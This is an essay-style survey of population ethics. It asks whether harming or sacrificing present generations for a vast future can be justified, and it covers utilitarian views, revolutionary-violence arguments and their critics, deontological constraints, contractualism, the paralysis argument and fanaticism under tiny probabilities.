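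A more practical defence is that killing everyone would almost never be the best available act. Both negative and traditional utilitarians have strong reasons to compromise with people who hold other values, since cooperation makes them more likely to achieve at least their most important aims. A negative utilitarian should also worry that an attempt might fail or backfire. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, wild animals would go on suffering without humans to help them, and sentient life might evolve again. A traditional utilitarian who tried to replace humanity using advanced AI would risk losing the happiness she hoped to create, or producing vast suffering instead. Knutsson thinks a careful and peaceful approach is plausibly better for her. He finds these considerations about equally strong for both forms of utilitarianism, so they don't favour either.

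These objections count heavily against any actual plan, but they don't refute the principle, because they make replacement wrong only while it is a bad bet. Anyone who became confident enough in the successors would no longer have this reason to hold back, and people who defend dead zones tend to be confident.

Some utilitarians would say that people get better results by following firm moral rules than by calculating, so a good utilitarian would train herself never to consider mass killing. Knutsson answers that the killing would still be right by utilitarianism's own standard, whatever her habits. He adds that the best habits differ between people, and that it might be useful for a president or dictator to be willing to kill in exceptional circumstances. He also argues that if people should ever calculate, they should presumably do so when the stakes are this high.

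Knutsson shows that the charge of world destruction is a poor reason to leave negative utilitarianism for the traditional kind, though both theories could still be wrong. Both add everything up, as economists tend to do. Johan Gustafsson accepts that many familiar objections apply to both, and has looked for new ones that apply only to negative utilitarianism. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson’s “Against Negative Utilitarianism”* argues that traditional utilitarianism faces worse versions of these new objections. Matti Häyry tries to change the theory instead. *Exit Duty Generator by Matti Häyry* summarises his proposal as aiming to reduce the frustration of people's needs, including the need not to have one's autonomy overridden. When meeting some people's needs would frustrate those of others, the proposal prescribes no act until a fuller ethical analysis has been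 done. A constraint against killing would block replacement more directly, but it would not change how outcomes are ranked.

### Very populous worlds

The average view is the obvious alternative to the total view for someone who wants a theory that doesn't simply add, but Tarsney and Thomas (2024) show in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that it largely fails to avoid the total view's verdicts. It fails because what a life adds on the average view depends on how everyone else fares, including people the choice doesn't affect.

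Imagine a background population of Z individuals with average welfare c, who exist whatever anyone does. Adding N people with average welfare w raises the overall average by

N × (w − c) / (N + Z).

If Z is very large, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the ranking depends on the numerator, N × (w − c). This is the critical-level formula, with the background average as the critical level. In a populous enough world, an average utilitarian therefore ranks options as a critical-level utilitarian would, or as a total utilitarian would if the background average is zero.

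In the version of History B where later people have a welfare of 50, the average view favoured A by 50 to 47. By Tarsney and Thomas's formula, adding a background of only 9.3 billion lives at a welfare of zero is enough to make B better. For the history with 500 billion people per century at a welfare of 1, about 52 trillion such lives are needed.

The real background population is probably larger than either. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 100 billion wild mammals were alive at any time in the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out, and that a tenth of them died each year. That gives 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals. The total for all vertebrates over the last 500 million years is at least 5 × 10²⁰. Since most of these animals were small and died young, their average welfare was likely close to zero, and perhaps below it. An average utilitarian would then reach nearly the same verdicts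 as a total utilitarian, including something very like the repugnant conclusion she had hoped to avoid.

She could object that a mouse should not count as much as a person. Weighting animals by lifespan and by the number of neurons in the cortex reduces the mammal count to about 10 trillion. The history of barely tolerable lives would then no longer be a problem for her, but the one where later people have a welfare of 50 still would be.

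Or she could ignore the past and average only over those her choices might still affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that people who do this can defeat their own aims. In their example, two people who agree on every fact and share this rule act one after the other. The first creates a slightly unhappy person in the second's future, purely to change the average the second will use. Both would have preferred a different outcome that was available to them. Besides, most choices will hardly change the numbers and welfare of wild animals over the next century, so even the future contains a large background population.

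A large background population greatly increases how much present welfare an average utilitarian would give up to protect future people. Tarsney and Thomas suppose that 10 billion people are alive now with an average welfare of 1, and that 10¹⁷ people with a welfare of 2 will follow unless a catastrophe prevents it. The chance of catastrophe starts at 50%. To cut that risk by one in a billion, an average utilitarian would give up about two billionths of a unit of welfare per person if there were no background population, and about four millionths if there were a background population of 10¹³ people with zero welfare. With 10²⁰ such people, she would give up 0.02 units, or 2% of present welfare, which matches the critical-level view.

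Even in an otherwise empty universe, averaging gives little protection to people who must suffer losses for a large and happy future. In the 2020 version of *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas calculated the greatest loss that an average utilitarian would impose on the present generation to bring about such a future. With no background population and a present average of 1.5, that loss is 5 million units per person. It can be this large because, as in History B, the generation that bears it is too small a share of everyone who ever lives to affect the average much.

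Views on which extra lives have diminishing value also approach a critical-level view as the background grows, and several egalitarian views come to resemble one that gives priority to the worse off. If the background consists mainly of alien civilisations, its average could be almost anything. An average above 95 would make History A better again, but only because every human life in either history would then lower the average, and A has fewer of them. These results don't apply to person-affecting views, which are unaffected by the past mammals because none is better or worse off in one history than in the other.

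## May one generation be sacrificed for the next?

A ranking of outcomes doesn't settle what anyone may do to bring about the better one. Someone could agree that History B is better than History A and still deny that any government may ruin the lives of 8 billion people to get it. Philosophers argued about this long before population ethics existed, at first as a puzzle about progress.

Immanuel Kant, in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), proposed that human reason can develop fully only in the species, because no single life is long enough. He found it strange that earlier generations toil on a building that only the last will have the good fortune to live in, but he thought this unavoidable if individuals die while their species goes on. He also gave war a large part in this progress, because devastation and exhaustion eventually push states into a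 league of nations, a step that reason could have recommended at the beginning "with far less sad experience".

Epoché Magazine's *Crimes of Logic in Kant's Universal History* finds a "dangerously understated capacity for sanctioned violence" in Kant's essay. But the earlier generations Kant describes build for later ones without intending to, and the plan is nature's rather than a ruler's. Nothing in the essay permits a leader to take over nature's role by starting a war to speed up progress. A year later, in the *Groundwork*, Kant forbade treating any person merely as a means.

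The Russian writer Alexander Herzen put the complaint more angrily in *From the Other Shore*, written around the failed revolutions of 1848. One of its speakers asks whether people alive today should be caryatids, the stone women who hold up parts of Greek temples, supporting a floor on which others will some day dance. He adds that an infinitely distant goal is a trap rather than a goal, and that a worker should at least get his wages or some pleasure from the work. Tsuguo Togawa, in *ゲルツェンの『向う岸から』について*, warns against simply equating the realists in these dialogues with Herzen, and calls the book very contradictory. In another passage Herzen cheers for chaos and destruction because the old world is holding back the future, so the caryatid argument can't rest on his authority.

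There are two objections to sacrificing one generation for the next. The promised benefits may never arrive, and even if they do, they will go to different people from those who made the sacrifice.

John Rawls discussed Kant and Herzen in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and thought their feelings natural but misplaced, because help can pass only from earlier generations to later ones. Nobody can change that, so it is neither just nor unjust. But the amount a society demands from each generation can be unjust. To find a fair amount, Rawls imagined people choosing a rule for saving without knowing which generation they belong to. Each generation would then save something, poor ones less than rich ones, until just institutions were secure. After that, nobody would have to keep accumulating. He criticised utilitarianism because it might demand heavy sacrifices from poor generations for the sake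 of much richer ones. Someone who might live in the first century of History B would have good reason to reject any rule that allowed such sacrifices. Rawls therefore accepts the uneven burdens that troubled Kant, but he gives no support to a dead zone.

### The case for revolutionary violence

Leon Trotsky had helped lead the Russian Revolution and was in exile when Stalin's courts began condemning his old comrades. Critics said he would have behaved no better than Stalin, since both believed that the end justifies the means. In a letter, Trotsky (1937) accepted this principle and denied that any means are "good or bad in themselves".

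Trotsky added conditions the next year in his pamphlet *Their Morals and Ours*. The end must itself be justified, he wrote, and it is if it increases humanity's power over nature and abolishes the power of some people over others. A means is permissible only if it really leads to the liberation of mankind. In an extract printed by Workers Vanguard, he ruled out methods that set some workers against others, that try to make the masses happy "without their participation", or that replace their confidence in themselves with worship of leaders. A planner who starves peasants to build factories for their grandchildren seems to fail this test.

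But Trotsky's own conduct shows how much the test could allow. In the same pamphlet he took full responsibility for a 1919 decree that made hostages of the relatives of commanders who went over to the enemy. He thought the revolution would have saved hundreds of thousands of lives if it had been less generous from the start. The relatives had done nothing and had not agreed to serve as a deterrent.

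Trotsky did have a fair answer to many of his critics. As Di Basilio argues in *Trotsky's Their Morals and Ours, Revisited*, "bourgeois morality" also excuses means it would otherwise forbid when they serve its own ends. A democratic government that bombs a city to shorten a war reasons in much the same way. This is a good reply to hypocritical critics, but it doesn't answer those who also condemn the bombing.

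Maurice Merleau-Ponty made a more philosophical case in *Humanism and Terror* (1947), a response to *Darkness at Noon*, Arthur Koestler's novel about the Moscow trials. He argued that every political order rests on violence and that liberal states hide theirs in colonies, wars and unemployment. In his view, people can choose only between kinds of violence, and revolutionary violence has a claim to support if it creates a society that no longer needs violence. Whether it does so becomes clear only later, so a politician's guilt depends partly on events he could not foresee. Merleau-Ponty suggested that Nikolai Bukharin, whom a Soviet court condemned in 1938, could be held responsible in light of later events, even though he was not a spy, because his opposition might have weakened the country before the German invasion.

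Such a standard gives no guidance while the killing is going on. Merleau-Ponty advised waiting to see whether the Soviet Union would justify its violence. He later gave up waiting, and in *Adventures of the Dialectic* (1955) he criticised the idea that a revolution could remain revolutionary once it had become a regime.

Herbert Marcuse's 1960s essay "Ethics and Revolution" has the most careful version of the argument. He proposed a "historical calculus" that compares the chances of human progress under a new society and under the existing one. The calculus has to include the victims of the existing order, such as those who die in its wars and from the poverty it could have ended. Marcuse admitted that there was something inhuman about such counting, but thought the inhumanity was already present in history. He also ruled out cruelty and indiscriminate terror because they would destroy the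 end that the revolution was meant to serve.

Suppose an existing order causes a million avoidable deaths a year, and a revolution would kill five million people and then end those deaths. After five years, the revolution would have killed fewer people than the old order. If gradual reform could have halved the yearly toll, that point would come after ten years instead. Marcuse's version of the argument is stronger than Mao's because the gain includes preventing deaths, not only making people born later happier. Anyone who rejects the revolution has to explain why the million deaths a year should count for less than the five million.

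### Would the objection survive a correct forecast?

Many of the famous replies concern prediction, and a good enough forecast would answer them.

Max Weber discussed a deferred-benefit argument in his lecture "Politics as a Vocation" (1919). During the First World War, some revolutionary socialists preferred a few more years of war followed by revolution to immediate peace without one. Weber thought the revolution could not bring socialism. At best it would clear away the remains of feudalism and leave a capitalist economy, and even a convinced socialist might reject years of war for that result. Under his "ethic of responsibility", politicians must answer for the foreseeable results of what they do, even if they meant well. Weber did not forbid dangerous means, but he said no ethics could settle when a good end justifies them. His objection would have been much weaker if the socialists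 had been right about the revolution.

The philosopher John Dewey (1938), in *On Their Morals and Ours*, agreed with Trotsky that only consequences can justify a means. But he distinguished two senses of "end", the result people actually get and the "end-in-view", which is the result they have in mind when they act. A sincere belief that violence will liberate mankind concerns only the end-in-view. To know whether the violence is justified, people must examine what it actually does and compare it with other ways of reaching the same goal.

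Dewey thought Trotsky had skipped this examination. Trotsky deduced the class struggle from a supposed law of history, like a doctor who deduces the only possible treatment from a law of biology and sees no need to examine any patients. Even if the law were true, it would not establish that the struggle leads to liberation, or which of the many ways of conducting it to choose. According to Novack (1965), Trotsky wanted to write a reply but other work prevented it. Dewey's objection is strong, but it does not challenge the moral principle. Given evidence that a policy would work and that nothing milder would, he would have had no further reason to oppose it.

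Karl Popper, in *Utopia and Violence* (1948), explained why such evidence is hard to get in the middle of a great transformation. Science can't choose an ideal society, so people will disagree about it as they disagree about religion, and a planner who needs everyone to work towards one ideal will have to silence the others. The work takes a long time, and people's ideas change while it goes on. If the goal changes too, the earlier sacrifices may have led away from it. The planner can prevent this only by suppressing criticism, which also suppresses reports that the plan is failing. (Soviet and Chinese planning supplied terrible examples.)

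A recent economic argument questions even the modest claim, which Mao took for granted in Moscow, that the population would grow back after a nuclear war. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in a *Summary thread* about the chapters of *Essays on Longtermism*, describe what three models of fertility imply after a disaster. If a pandemic kills people but leaves buildings and machines intact, only the Malthusian model clearly predicts that the population will recover. If an asteroid destroys people, capital and natural resources in equal proportion, none of the three does. In these models, the economic causes of fertility don't depend on the size of the economy, so there is no particular reason to expect a smaller population to grow back.

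Isaiah Berlin's objection is about both prediction and the goal itself. In "The Pursuit of the Ideal" (1988), he wrote that the eggs have been broken and the habit of breaking them grows, while the omelette remains invisible. He also thought that genuine values such as liberty and equality conflict, so a society that fully realised all of them is impossible in principle, and no forecast could show that one was on its way. This is a good answer to someone who would accept any sacrifice for a perfect society, but it doesn't answer someone who promises only a limited improvement, such as the rise from 50 to 80 in History B.

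Popper's other argument would hold even if forecasts were perfect. He denied that one generation's misery may be a mere means to the happiness of later ones, however great or lasting that happiness is. He argued that all generations are equally transitory and have "an equal right to be considered". He added that accepting such a sacrifice in principle would mean sacrificing each future period to the one after it. If ruining another century could always improve all the centuries after it, a consistent planner would keep ruining centuries, and no generation would ever enjoy the promised benefits.

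Anyone who expects an endless future risks justifying the sacrifice of every generation for the next, but a planner could avoid this regress by showing that one sacrifice is enough. Popper's claim that all generations have an equal right to be considered is harder to answer. His rule against ever balancing one person's misery against another's happiness does little against Marcuse, who was balancing misery against misery. To answer Marcuse, a critic must explain why it matters who causes the misery.

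Albert Camus argued in *The Rebel* (1951) that a slave who refuses an order asserts, for everyone and not only for himself, that there is a limit to what anyone may do to a human being. He thought a revolution that treats living people as raw material denies the principle that made the revolt legitimate. Camus admired Ivan Kaliayev, a Russian revolutionary who set out in 1905 to kill a grand duke with a bomb, held back because there were children in the carriage, and killed him two days later. Kaliayev then accepted that he should be executed for it. Camus thought that people who are not certain of an absolute end may sacrifice only themselves for it.

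If the certainty is justified, the last point fails, but the point about the slave still holds, because the starving peasant has the same standing whether or not the factories work. That point is strongest, however, against movements that appeal to human dignity. A utilitarian who never claimed that each person sets a limit isn't contradicting herself, so Camus would first have to persuade her that the limit exists.

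### When constraints give way

Philosophers today call this limit a constraint. According to *The ethics of harming* (2024), a doctoral thesis from the University of St Andrews, people seem to have a duty to save five strangers rather than one, but seem forbidden to throw a bystander onto a grenade to shield five strangers from the blast. Five people live and one dies in both cases, but in the second, someone kills the bystander and uses his body to save the others.

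Absolutists think no number of strangers would make this permissible. Most defenders of constraints today accept a threshold above which it is. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument, and altruistic longtermism* describes a view on which killing one person to save three is wrong but killing one to save billions is permissible, because the benefit is large enough relative to the harm.

A threshold of that kind gives the first generation little protection when the future is vast. In History B, the extra welfare of the later centuries is about nineteen times the first generation's loss. If inflicted harm counts for ten times as much as an equal benefit, ruining the first century is still permissible. If it counts for a hundred times as much, ruining the century is wrong, but it becomes permissible again if the better future lasts 47 centuries instead of nine. If each extra century adds the same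 amount of welfare, a long enough future will exceed any fixed ratio.

Moderates can avoid this by restricting which benefits count towards the threshold. In the examples that make thresholds attractive, the killing saves people who would otherwise die. But most of History B's benefits go to people who would otherwise never exist, and moderates don't have to think that creating a happy person is as urgent as saving one. If they exclude benefits of this kind, the extra welfare of the later centuries might not count at all. Marcuse's revolution could still meet the threshold, since many of the people it would save are already alive.

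Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill rely on a much more cautious principle in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They use a "stakes-sensitivity argument" to get from the claim that the best options are those best for the far future to the claim that people ought to choose them. Its first premise is that one ought to choose an option close to the best when the stakes are very high, there are no serious side-constraints, and the personal sacrifices are comparatively minor. Its second premise is that the most important decisions facing people today meet these conditions. Their main examples are how to spend charitable money and which career to follow.

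A dead zone fails the first premise's conditions in two ways, because it violates a serious constraint and takes almost everything from its victims. The mathematical proof that the best options overall are also nearly the best for the far future is restricted too, since it first removes every option with net expected harm in the near term.

Greaves and MacAskill also ask whether their view could justify atrocities, such as the guillotine if the French Revolution made the world more liberal and democratic in the long run. They think it would not, because absolute or nearly absolute constraints are much more plausible for acts this serious, and people can almost always get a similar long-term benefit without violating them. They write that France could have had liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror.

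The second reason depends on history and may not hold in every case. A defender of a dead zone will claim to have found an exception. That leaves only the first reason against it, so it matters a great deal whether that reason is an absolute constraint. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* calls the principle extremely modest because moderate views already let even the most serious constraints give way when the stakes are high enough. This is a fair defence of giving to long-term causes, but it also shows why a moderate can't dismiss every dead zone in advance.

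Mogensen finds strong grounds for rejecting a broader version, which he calls the Stakes Principle. Under this principle, constraints and personal freedoms tend to become insignificant when the stakes are high, so people ought simply to do whatever is best. A defender of a dead zone would need this broader version. Mogensen also thinks that the non-identity problem may block any argument that people have a duty to produce a better future because of its value, at least when that future would contain different people.

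Greaves and MacAskill answer the second point with the example of climate change. Almost all the expected damage will fall on people not yet born, and any climate policy will change who those people are, yet governments clearly ought to act. That seems right, but it establishes only a duty to protect later people from damage. A duty to harm people now so that later people may flourish would need more support.

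### Tiny benefits and terrible losses

Another way to keep a vast future's benefits from outweighing early harms is to stop adding them up. Under contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory, an act is acceptable only if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person may object only on the basis of what happens to him or her, and we compare objections one by one, so a hundred people's headaches can't together outweigh one person's death.

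Emma Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, applies this to the long term. In her example, 100 million people each have a 0.005% risk of a fatal disease. A cheap pill would remove the risk for all of them and save 5,000 lives in expectation, but the money could instead buy a nearly certain cure for Arthur, who already has the disease. Arthur can complain of almost certain death, while each of the others can complain only of a 0.005% risk. If the strength of a complaint depends on the person's prospects beforehand, Arthur's is the strongest, and the money should go to his cure.

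Some contractualists look at outcomes instead. About 5,000 people will turn out to have the disease, and on this view each has a complaint as strong as Arthur's. Curran answers that the risks longtermists worry about are rarely independent from person to person. If all 100 million people share one risk, such as an asteroid strike, either everybody dies or nobody does, and the pill only makes the disaster slightly less likely. Each complaint of death then shrinks by 99.995%. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, she argues that the conflict extends to other plausible forms of scepticism about adding up benefits.

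Contractualism appears to favour paying for one patient's expensive treatment over protecting a city of 10 million from a volcano that has a 0.05% chance of killing everyone there. A government should surely protect the city. Curran takes this problem seriously and suggests judging a whole programme of disaster protection, which can be almost certain to save lives somewhere, instead of each project alone. But then the success of the other projects could be used to justify a useless one. This weakness would be serious in a revolutionary programme, because officials who may justify a whole plan of industrialisation at once can include a purge that contributes nothing to it.

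Curran is writing about whom to help, whereas a dead zone involves harming people, which ought to be harder to justify. She also assumes, in the longtermists' favour, that future people have complaints like anyone else's. Even so, contractualism gives the first generation of History B a strong case. Each of its members loses 70 units, while each later person can claim at most 30, the difference between 50 and 80, and the number of later people doesn't change that comparison.

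The result would change if the later people were much worse off without the transition. If each of them would otherwise live at −50, and ruining the first century raised them to 50, each would have 100 units at stake, against 70 for each victim. One-by-one comparison would then favour ruining the first century, even if the beneficiaries were fewer than the victims. So a defender of the first generation needs a constraint against doing harm, not just a limit on adding up small benefits.

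### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue in *The paralysis argument* that such a constraint has absurd results once people consider the long-term effects of ordinary acts. A drive to the supermarket slightly delays other traffic, which can change when strangers conceive and therefore who is born. Some of the people born as a result will cause fatal accidents, and others will prevent them. Over the centuries, one shopping trip may cause thousands of deaths and prevent as many.

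"The Paralysis Argument" describes a game with a pair of enchanted dice. A low roll saves a stranger's life, a high roll kills one, and the player gets a dollar either way. If doing harm counts against an act more than doing equal good counts for it, nobody should play. But driving to the shop is much the same bet, since the trip could also end up saving or killing a stranger, and the driver gets groceries either way.

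The argument starts from the common beliefs that doing harm is worse than allowing it and that causing a harm matters more than producing an equal benefit. It also relies on the premise that producing a benefit is no better than letting it happen, since someone with a vial of medicine that could save one patient should give it to another person who can use it to save five.

Suppose causing a death counts three times as much as allowing a death or saving a life. If someone's drive to the shops causes 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000 others, it scores −3,000 + 1,000, or −2,000. Staying at home, which merely allows 1,000 deaths and 1,000 rescues, scores zero. It follows that people should move as little as possible until they die. MacAskill and Mogensen think this conclusion is absurd and shows that something in ordinary non-consequentialist morality has to change.

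Their preferred way out is to do enough good to outweigh the harm. Rhys Southan explains in his *Summary* of the paper that even people who believe in the constraint can allow some harm for disproportionately large benefits, and that only tireless work for the long-term future could provide benefits that large. In the example, the driver's work would have to save more than 2,000 additional lives.

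Letting enormous later benefits excuse harm seems to support a deferred-benefit argument, but the harms in question are ones that nobody can foresee or connect to a particular act. A constraint that covered only foreseeable harm would permit shopping and still forbid a planned famine. MacAskill and Mogensen reject the objection that unforeseeable effects don't count. Still, many readers will find it easier to give up responsibility for unknown accidents in the distant future than to accept that large enough benefits excuse deliberate harm.

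The doctrine of double effect offers another answer to the paralysis argument, since the driver doesn't intend the later deaths. But the same reasoning applies to a government that foresees mass starvation as a side effect, because it doesn't intend that either. A rule about what people can foresee better protects the victims of a dead zone. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, defends the older distinction between doing and allowing harm and thinks it is well suited to guiding real decisions with long-term effects.

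Ordinary people may also have good reasons not to weigh everyone in history equally. In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, another chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Stefan Riedener argues that caring as much about people in the far future as about our contemporaries would make our lives less authentic and less meaningful. He still thinks we should probably do much more for the far future than we do now. His argument supports some freedom for people to favour those around them, but it doesn't explain what the victims of a dead zone could demand from a planner who feels no such attachment.

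### Who could authorise the harm?

Consent can greatly change what one person may do to another. A surgeon may cut a patient who has agreed to the operation, and someone may choose to give up a comfortable life, or even their life, for people not yet born. If everyone who would suffer in a transition understood the risks and volunteered, most objections about rights would disappear. But a catastrophe on the scale of Mao's war would also harm infants and people who refuse, and nobody can volunteer on their behalf.

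A vote is a weaker kind of permission. A majority can legitimately tax the people it outvoted, and many people think it may also impose military service in an emergency. But a vote by 60% of a country that the other 40% should starve would be hard to defend. If the young outvoted the old for a plan whose benefits would arrive in thirty years, their votes would show that they accepted the risk for themselves, but not that the old did.

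Sometimes a risk of harm is in everyone's interest beforehand. For example, a treatment might give each person a 90% chance of five extra good years and a 10% chance of losing thirty. The expected gain is 4.5 years and the expected loss is 3, so everyone might reasonably accept it, although one person in ten will regret it. A government could make a similar argument for a dangerous transition, but it works only if the same people face the risk and stand to benefit, and only while no one knows who the losers will be. The first generation of History B has no share in the later gains, so its members' prospects are worse.

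Defenders might appeal to what people would have agreed to if they had not known when they would live. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 188 billion people in History B has only about a 4% chance of living in the ruined century, and an expected welfare of about 76, compared with 50 in History A. Someone who wanted the highest expected welfare would therefore choose B, but Rawls's choosers would not, because they pay special attention to the worst position they might occupy. The two histories also contain different numbers of people, so it isn't clear who is supposed to be choosing. Even if these problems were solved, a hypothetical agreement wouldn't bind anyone, just as a person who would have accepted a bet at good odds owes nothing if nobody offered it to her.

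The people who benefit can't give permission for the sacrifice either. They don't exist when the decision is made, and even if they did, they would have no right to consent to someone else's death. Their later gratitude is also poor evidence that the sacrifice was justified. People born after a catastrophe may be glad it happened because they would not otherwise exist, but people born after a much worse one could be glad for the same reason. Popper's planner, who stamps out all memory of competing ideals, would also shape the views of the generation that is supposed to judge him.

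In a paper on institutional reform, Tyler John and William MacAskill complain that governments tend to consider only the current generation, or even the current election cycle. Future people need someone to speak for them because they can't object themselves, especially when the living want to leave them with a ruined climate or exhausted soil. A representative could demand that a parliament consider their interests and could challenge policies that harm them. But if a planner proposed to let millions of people die for the sake of later generations, neither the representative nor the planner would have the authority to accept on the victims' behalf. Popper took two rules from legal proceedings, that one should hear both sides and that a party to a case is a poor judge of it. A leader who will choose the victims, run the transition and announce whether it succeeded breaks the second rule at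 every stage.

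## Should a tiny chance of a vast future decide the matter?

Suppose a planner accepts no constraint against killing and counts future lives as fully as present ones. She can let all 8 billion people now alive die, which would create a one-in-a-trillion chance of a future with 10²⁴ good lives. Suppose also, for now, that no future people would exist if she held back. The expected number of future lives is 10²⁴ × 10⁻¹², or a trillion, which is 125 times the number of people who would die. On the total view, letting them die has the higher expected value. But if a trillion civilisations made the same choice, on average only one would get its vast future, and the deaths in the others would achieve nothing.

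Philosophers call someone a fanatic if they would accept this bet however long the odds become, as long as the prize grows to match. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines the view as the claim that, for any finite good v and any probability ε above zero, there is some finite good V large enough that a chance ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain.

Numbers this large appear in serious work. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his writing on human extinction, has estimated that an interstellar civilisation could support at least 10⁵² digital lives. He concluded that cutting the risk of an existential catastrophe by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth far more than a billion lives. He was arguing for preventing catastrophes, but a defender of a dead zone can use the same numbers.

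### A mugger without a gun

Bostrom also wrote the best-known attack on this way of reasoning. In his short dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a man demands the wallet of Blaise Pascal, the mathematician who argued that even a small chance of heaven is worth any earthly sacrifice. The mugger realises he has forgotten his gun, so he offers to come back tomorrow with ten times the money, or 100 livres, if Pascal hands over the wallet. Pascal thinks there may be one chance in 1,000 that he is honest, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the money, or 20,000 livres. Pascal sensibly answers that a stranger is much less likely to return with the larger sum.

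The mugger now claims to have magical powers. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has them and will use them to keep any promise he makes. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, which is an expected 100 days in exchange for one, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

Pascal's answer about the 20,000 livres was good, and he should have stuck to it. If he had made the probability fall at least as fast as the promise grew, no promise could have tempted him. The same rule should apply to a planner who answers every objection by claiming a larger future. But this is advice about setting probabilities, and it doesn't help someone who, after careful thought, still assigns a tiny probability to an enormous good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*,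 wrote that he had no satisfactory resolution. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), the mugger appeals to plausible facts about humanity's long-term future instead of magic, and to the minute chance that an everyday act will affect that future.

### The devil's trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that fanaticism is hard to dismiss because the alternatives also have problems. In its example, God has given a dying person a ticket for one more happy year. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, which seems a wonderful trade. He then offers a hundred years, again multiplying the probability by 0.999, and so on.

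| Trades accepted | Happy years on the ticket | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 1 followed by 1,000 zeros | about 37% |
| 27,600 | 1 followed by 27,600 zeros | about one in a trillion |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | less than one in 10²¹ |

Each ticket looks better than the one before, yet whoever accepts all 50,000 trades will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features:

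- Recklessness, which is nearly the same as fanaticism: any sure good is worth giving up for an arbitrarily small chance of some large enough good.
- Timidity: for some prizes, no increase in size, however large, makes up for a slight drop in probability. This holds however strictly one defines "slight".
- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

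The proof follows the devil's method. If a theory is not timid, the devil can always find a prize large enough to make the next ticket better than the one before. If betterness is also transitive, the final ticket is better than the first. He can start from any sure good and work down to any probability above zero, so the theory is reckless.

Recklessness also has strange results. In the St Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize is 2 units if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds 1 unit to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. This makes the gamble worth more than any prize it can give, so every winner should want to exchange the winnings for another go. Beckstead and Thomas construct a similar gamble for any reckless theory, even one that doesn't use expected value. They also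 show that under mild assumptions a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. The planner who sacrificed 8 billion people for a chance of 10²⁴ lives would have to give up even a guaranteed 10²⁴ lives for any chance, however small, of infinitely many.

The usual explanation for timidity is that value has an upper limit. Suppose ten billion happy years come very close to that limit, and someone must choose between two coin tosses. In the first, heads brings ten billion happy years and tails brings an hour of misery. The second increases the happy years to 10⁸⁰ but makes the misery one second longer. The extra happy years add so little value that the timid choice may be the first toss, to avoid the extra second of misery.

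A limit on the value of the whole world also makes decisions depend on distant events. If wonderful things have happened in remote galaxies, the world may already be near its limit, and rescuing hundreds of millions of people from poverty would add almost nothing. Timidity doesn't rule out long shots either. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians are almost sure that the past was as good as the present, but can't quite exclude a conspiracy to hide its horrors. If the past was good, the world is already nearly perfect, and helping everyone now alive would barely improve it. So it may be better to choose a policy that helps only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true.

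Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave non-transitivity to others. The problem with it is easiest to see in someone who prefers each of the devil's tickets to the one before but also prefers the first to the fifty-thousandth. The devil could charge her a small fee for each swap until she was back at the ticket she started with, and then begin again.

### Wilkinson's defence and Russell's reply

Wilkinson thinks philosophers should accept fanaticism. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save one life, or on research into computing with an exotic form of matter. The research has perhaps one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. He notes that the research would have the higher expected value even if the bednets saved a billion people. He finds this counterintuitive, but gives several reasons to distrust that intuition.

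People often judge small probabilities badly. In one experiment, many participants thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one without any risk. In another, jurors were as likely to convict when the fingerprint evidence had a false-positive rate of one in 100 as when the rate was one in a million. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* replies that the objection to fanaticism doesn't rest only on first impressions, because the conviction gets stronger as people reflect. The experiments are also weak evidence about the planner's case, because they show people treating 1% as if it were zero, which is a serious mistake and a much larger one than treating one in a trillion as zero.

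Wilkinson's other arguments don't depend on psychology. One starts from the principle that multiplying all the values in two gambles by the same number shouldn't change which gamble is better. Suppose someone says that a one-in-a-trillion chance of a prize, however large, is never better than saving 8 billion people for certain, but that the same chance of a large enough prize is better than saving one person. If we multiply both values in the second comparison by 8 billion, her verdict changes, which violates the principle. She could avoid this by saying that no prize at those odds is better than saving even one person. But then there must be two almost identical probabilities, between one in a trillion and certainty, where an astronomical prize at the lower probability is no better than a trivial prize at the higher one.

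Wilkinson thinks his strongest argument is about ancient history. Nobody knows exactly how much good there was in the ancient Indus Valley, and nothing anyone does now can change the amount. Yet if fanaticism is false, that uncertainty can affect a choice. A person who is uncertain may have to judge a risky option better than a safe one, even though she knows she would judge it no better once she learned the facts, whatever they were. Years of archaeology would then be pointless, because she already knows what she would conclude.

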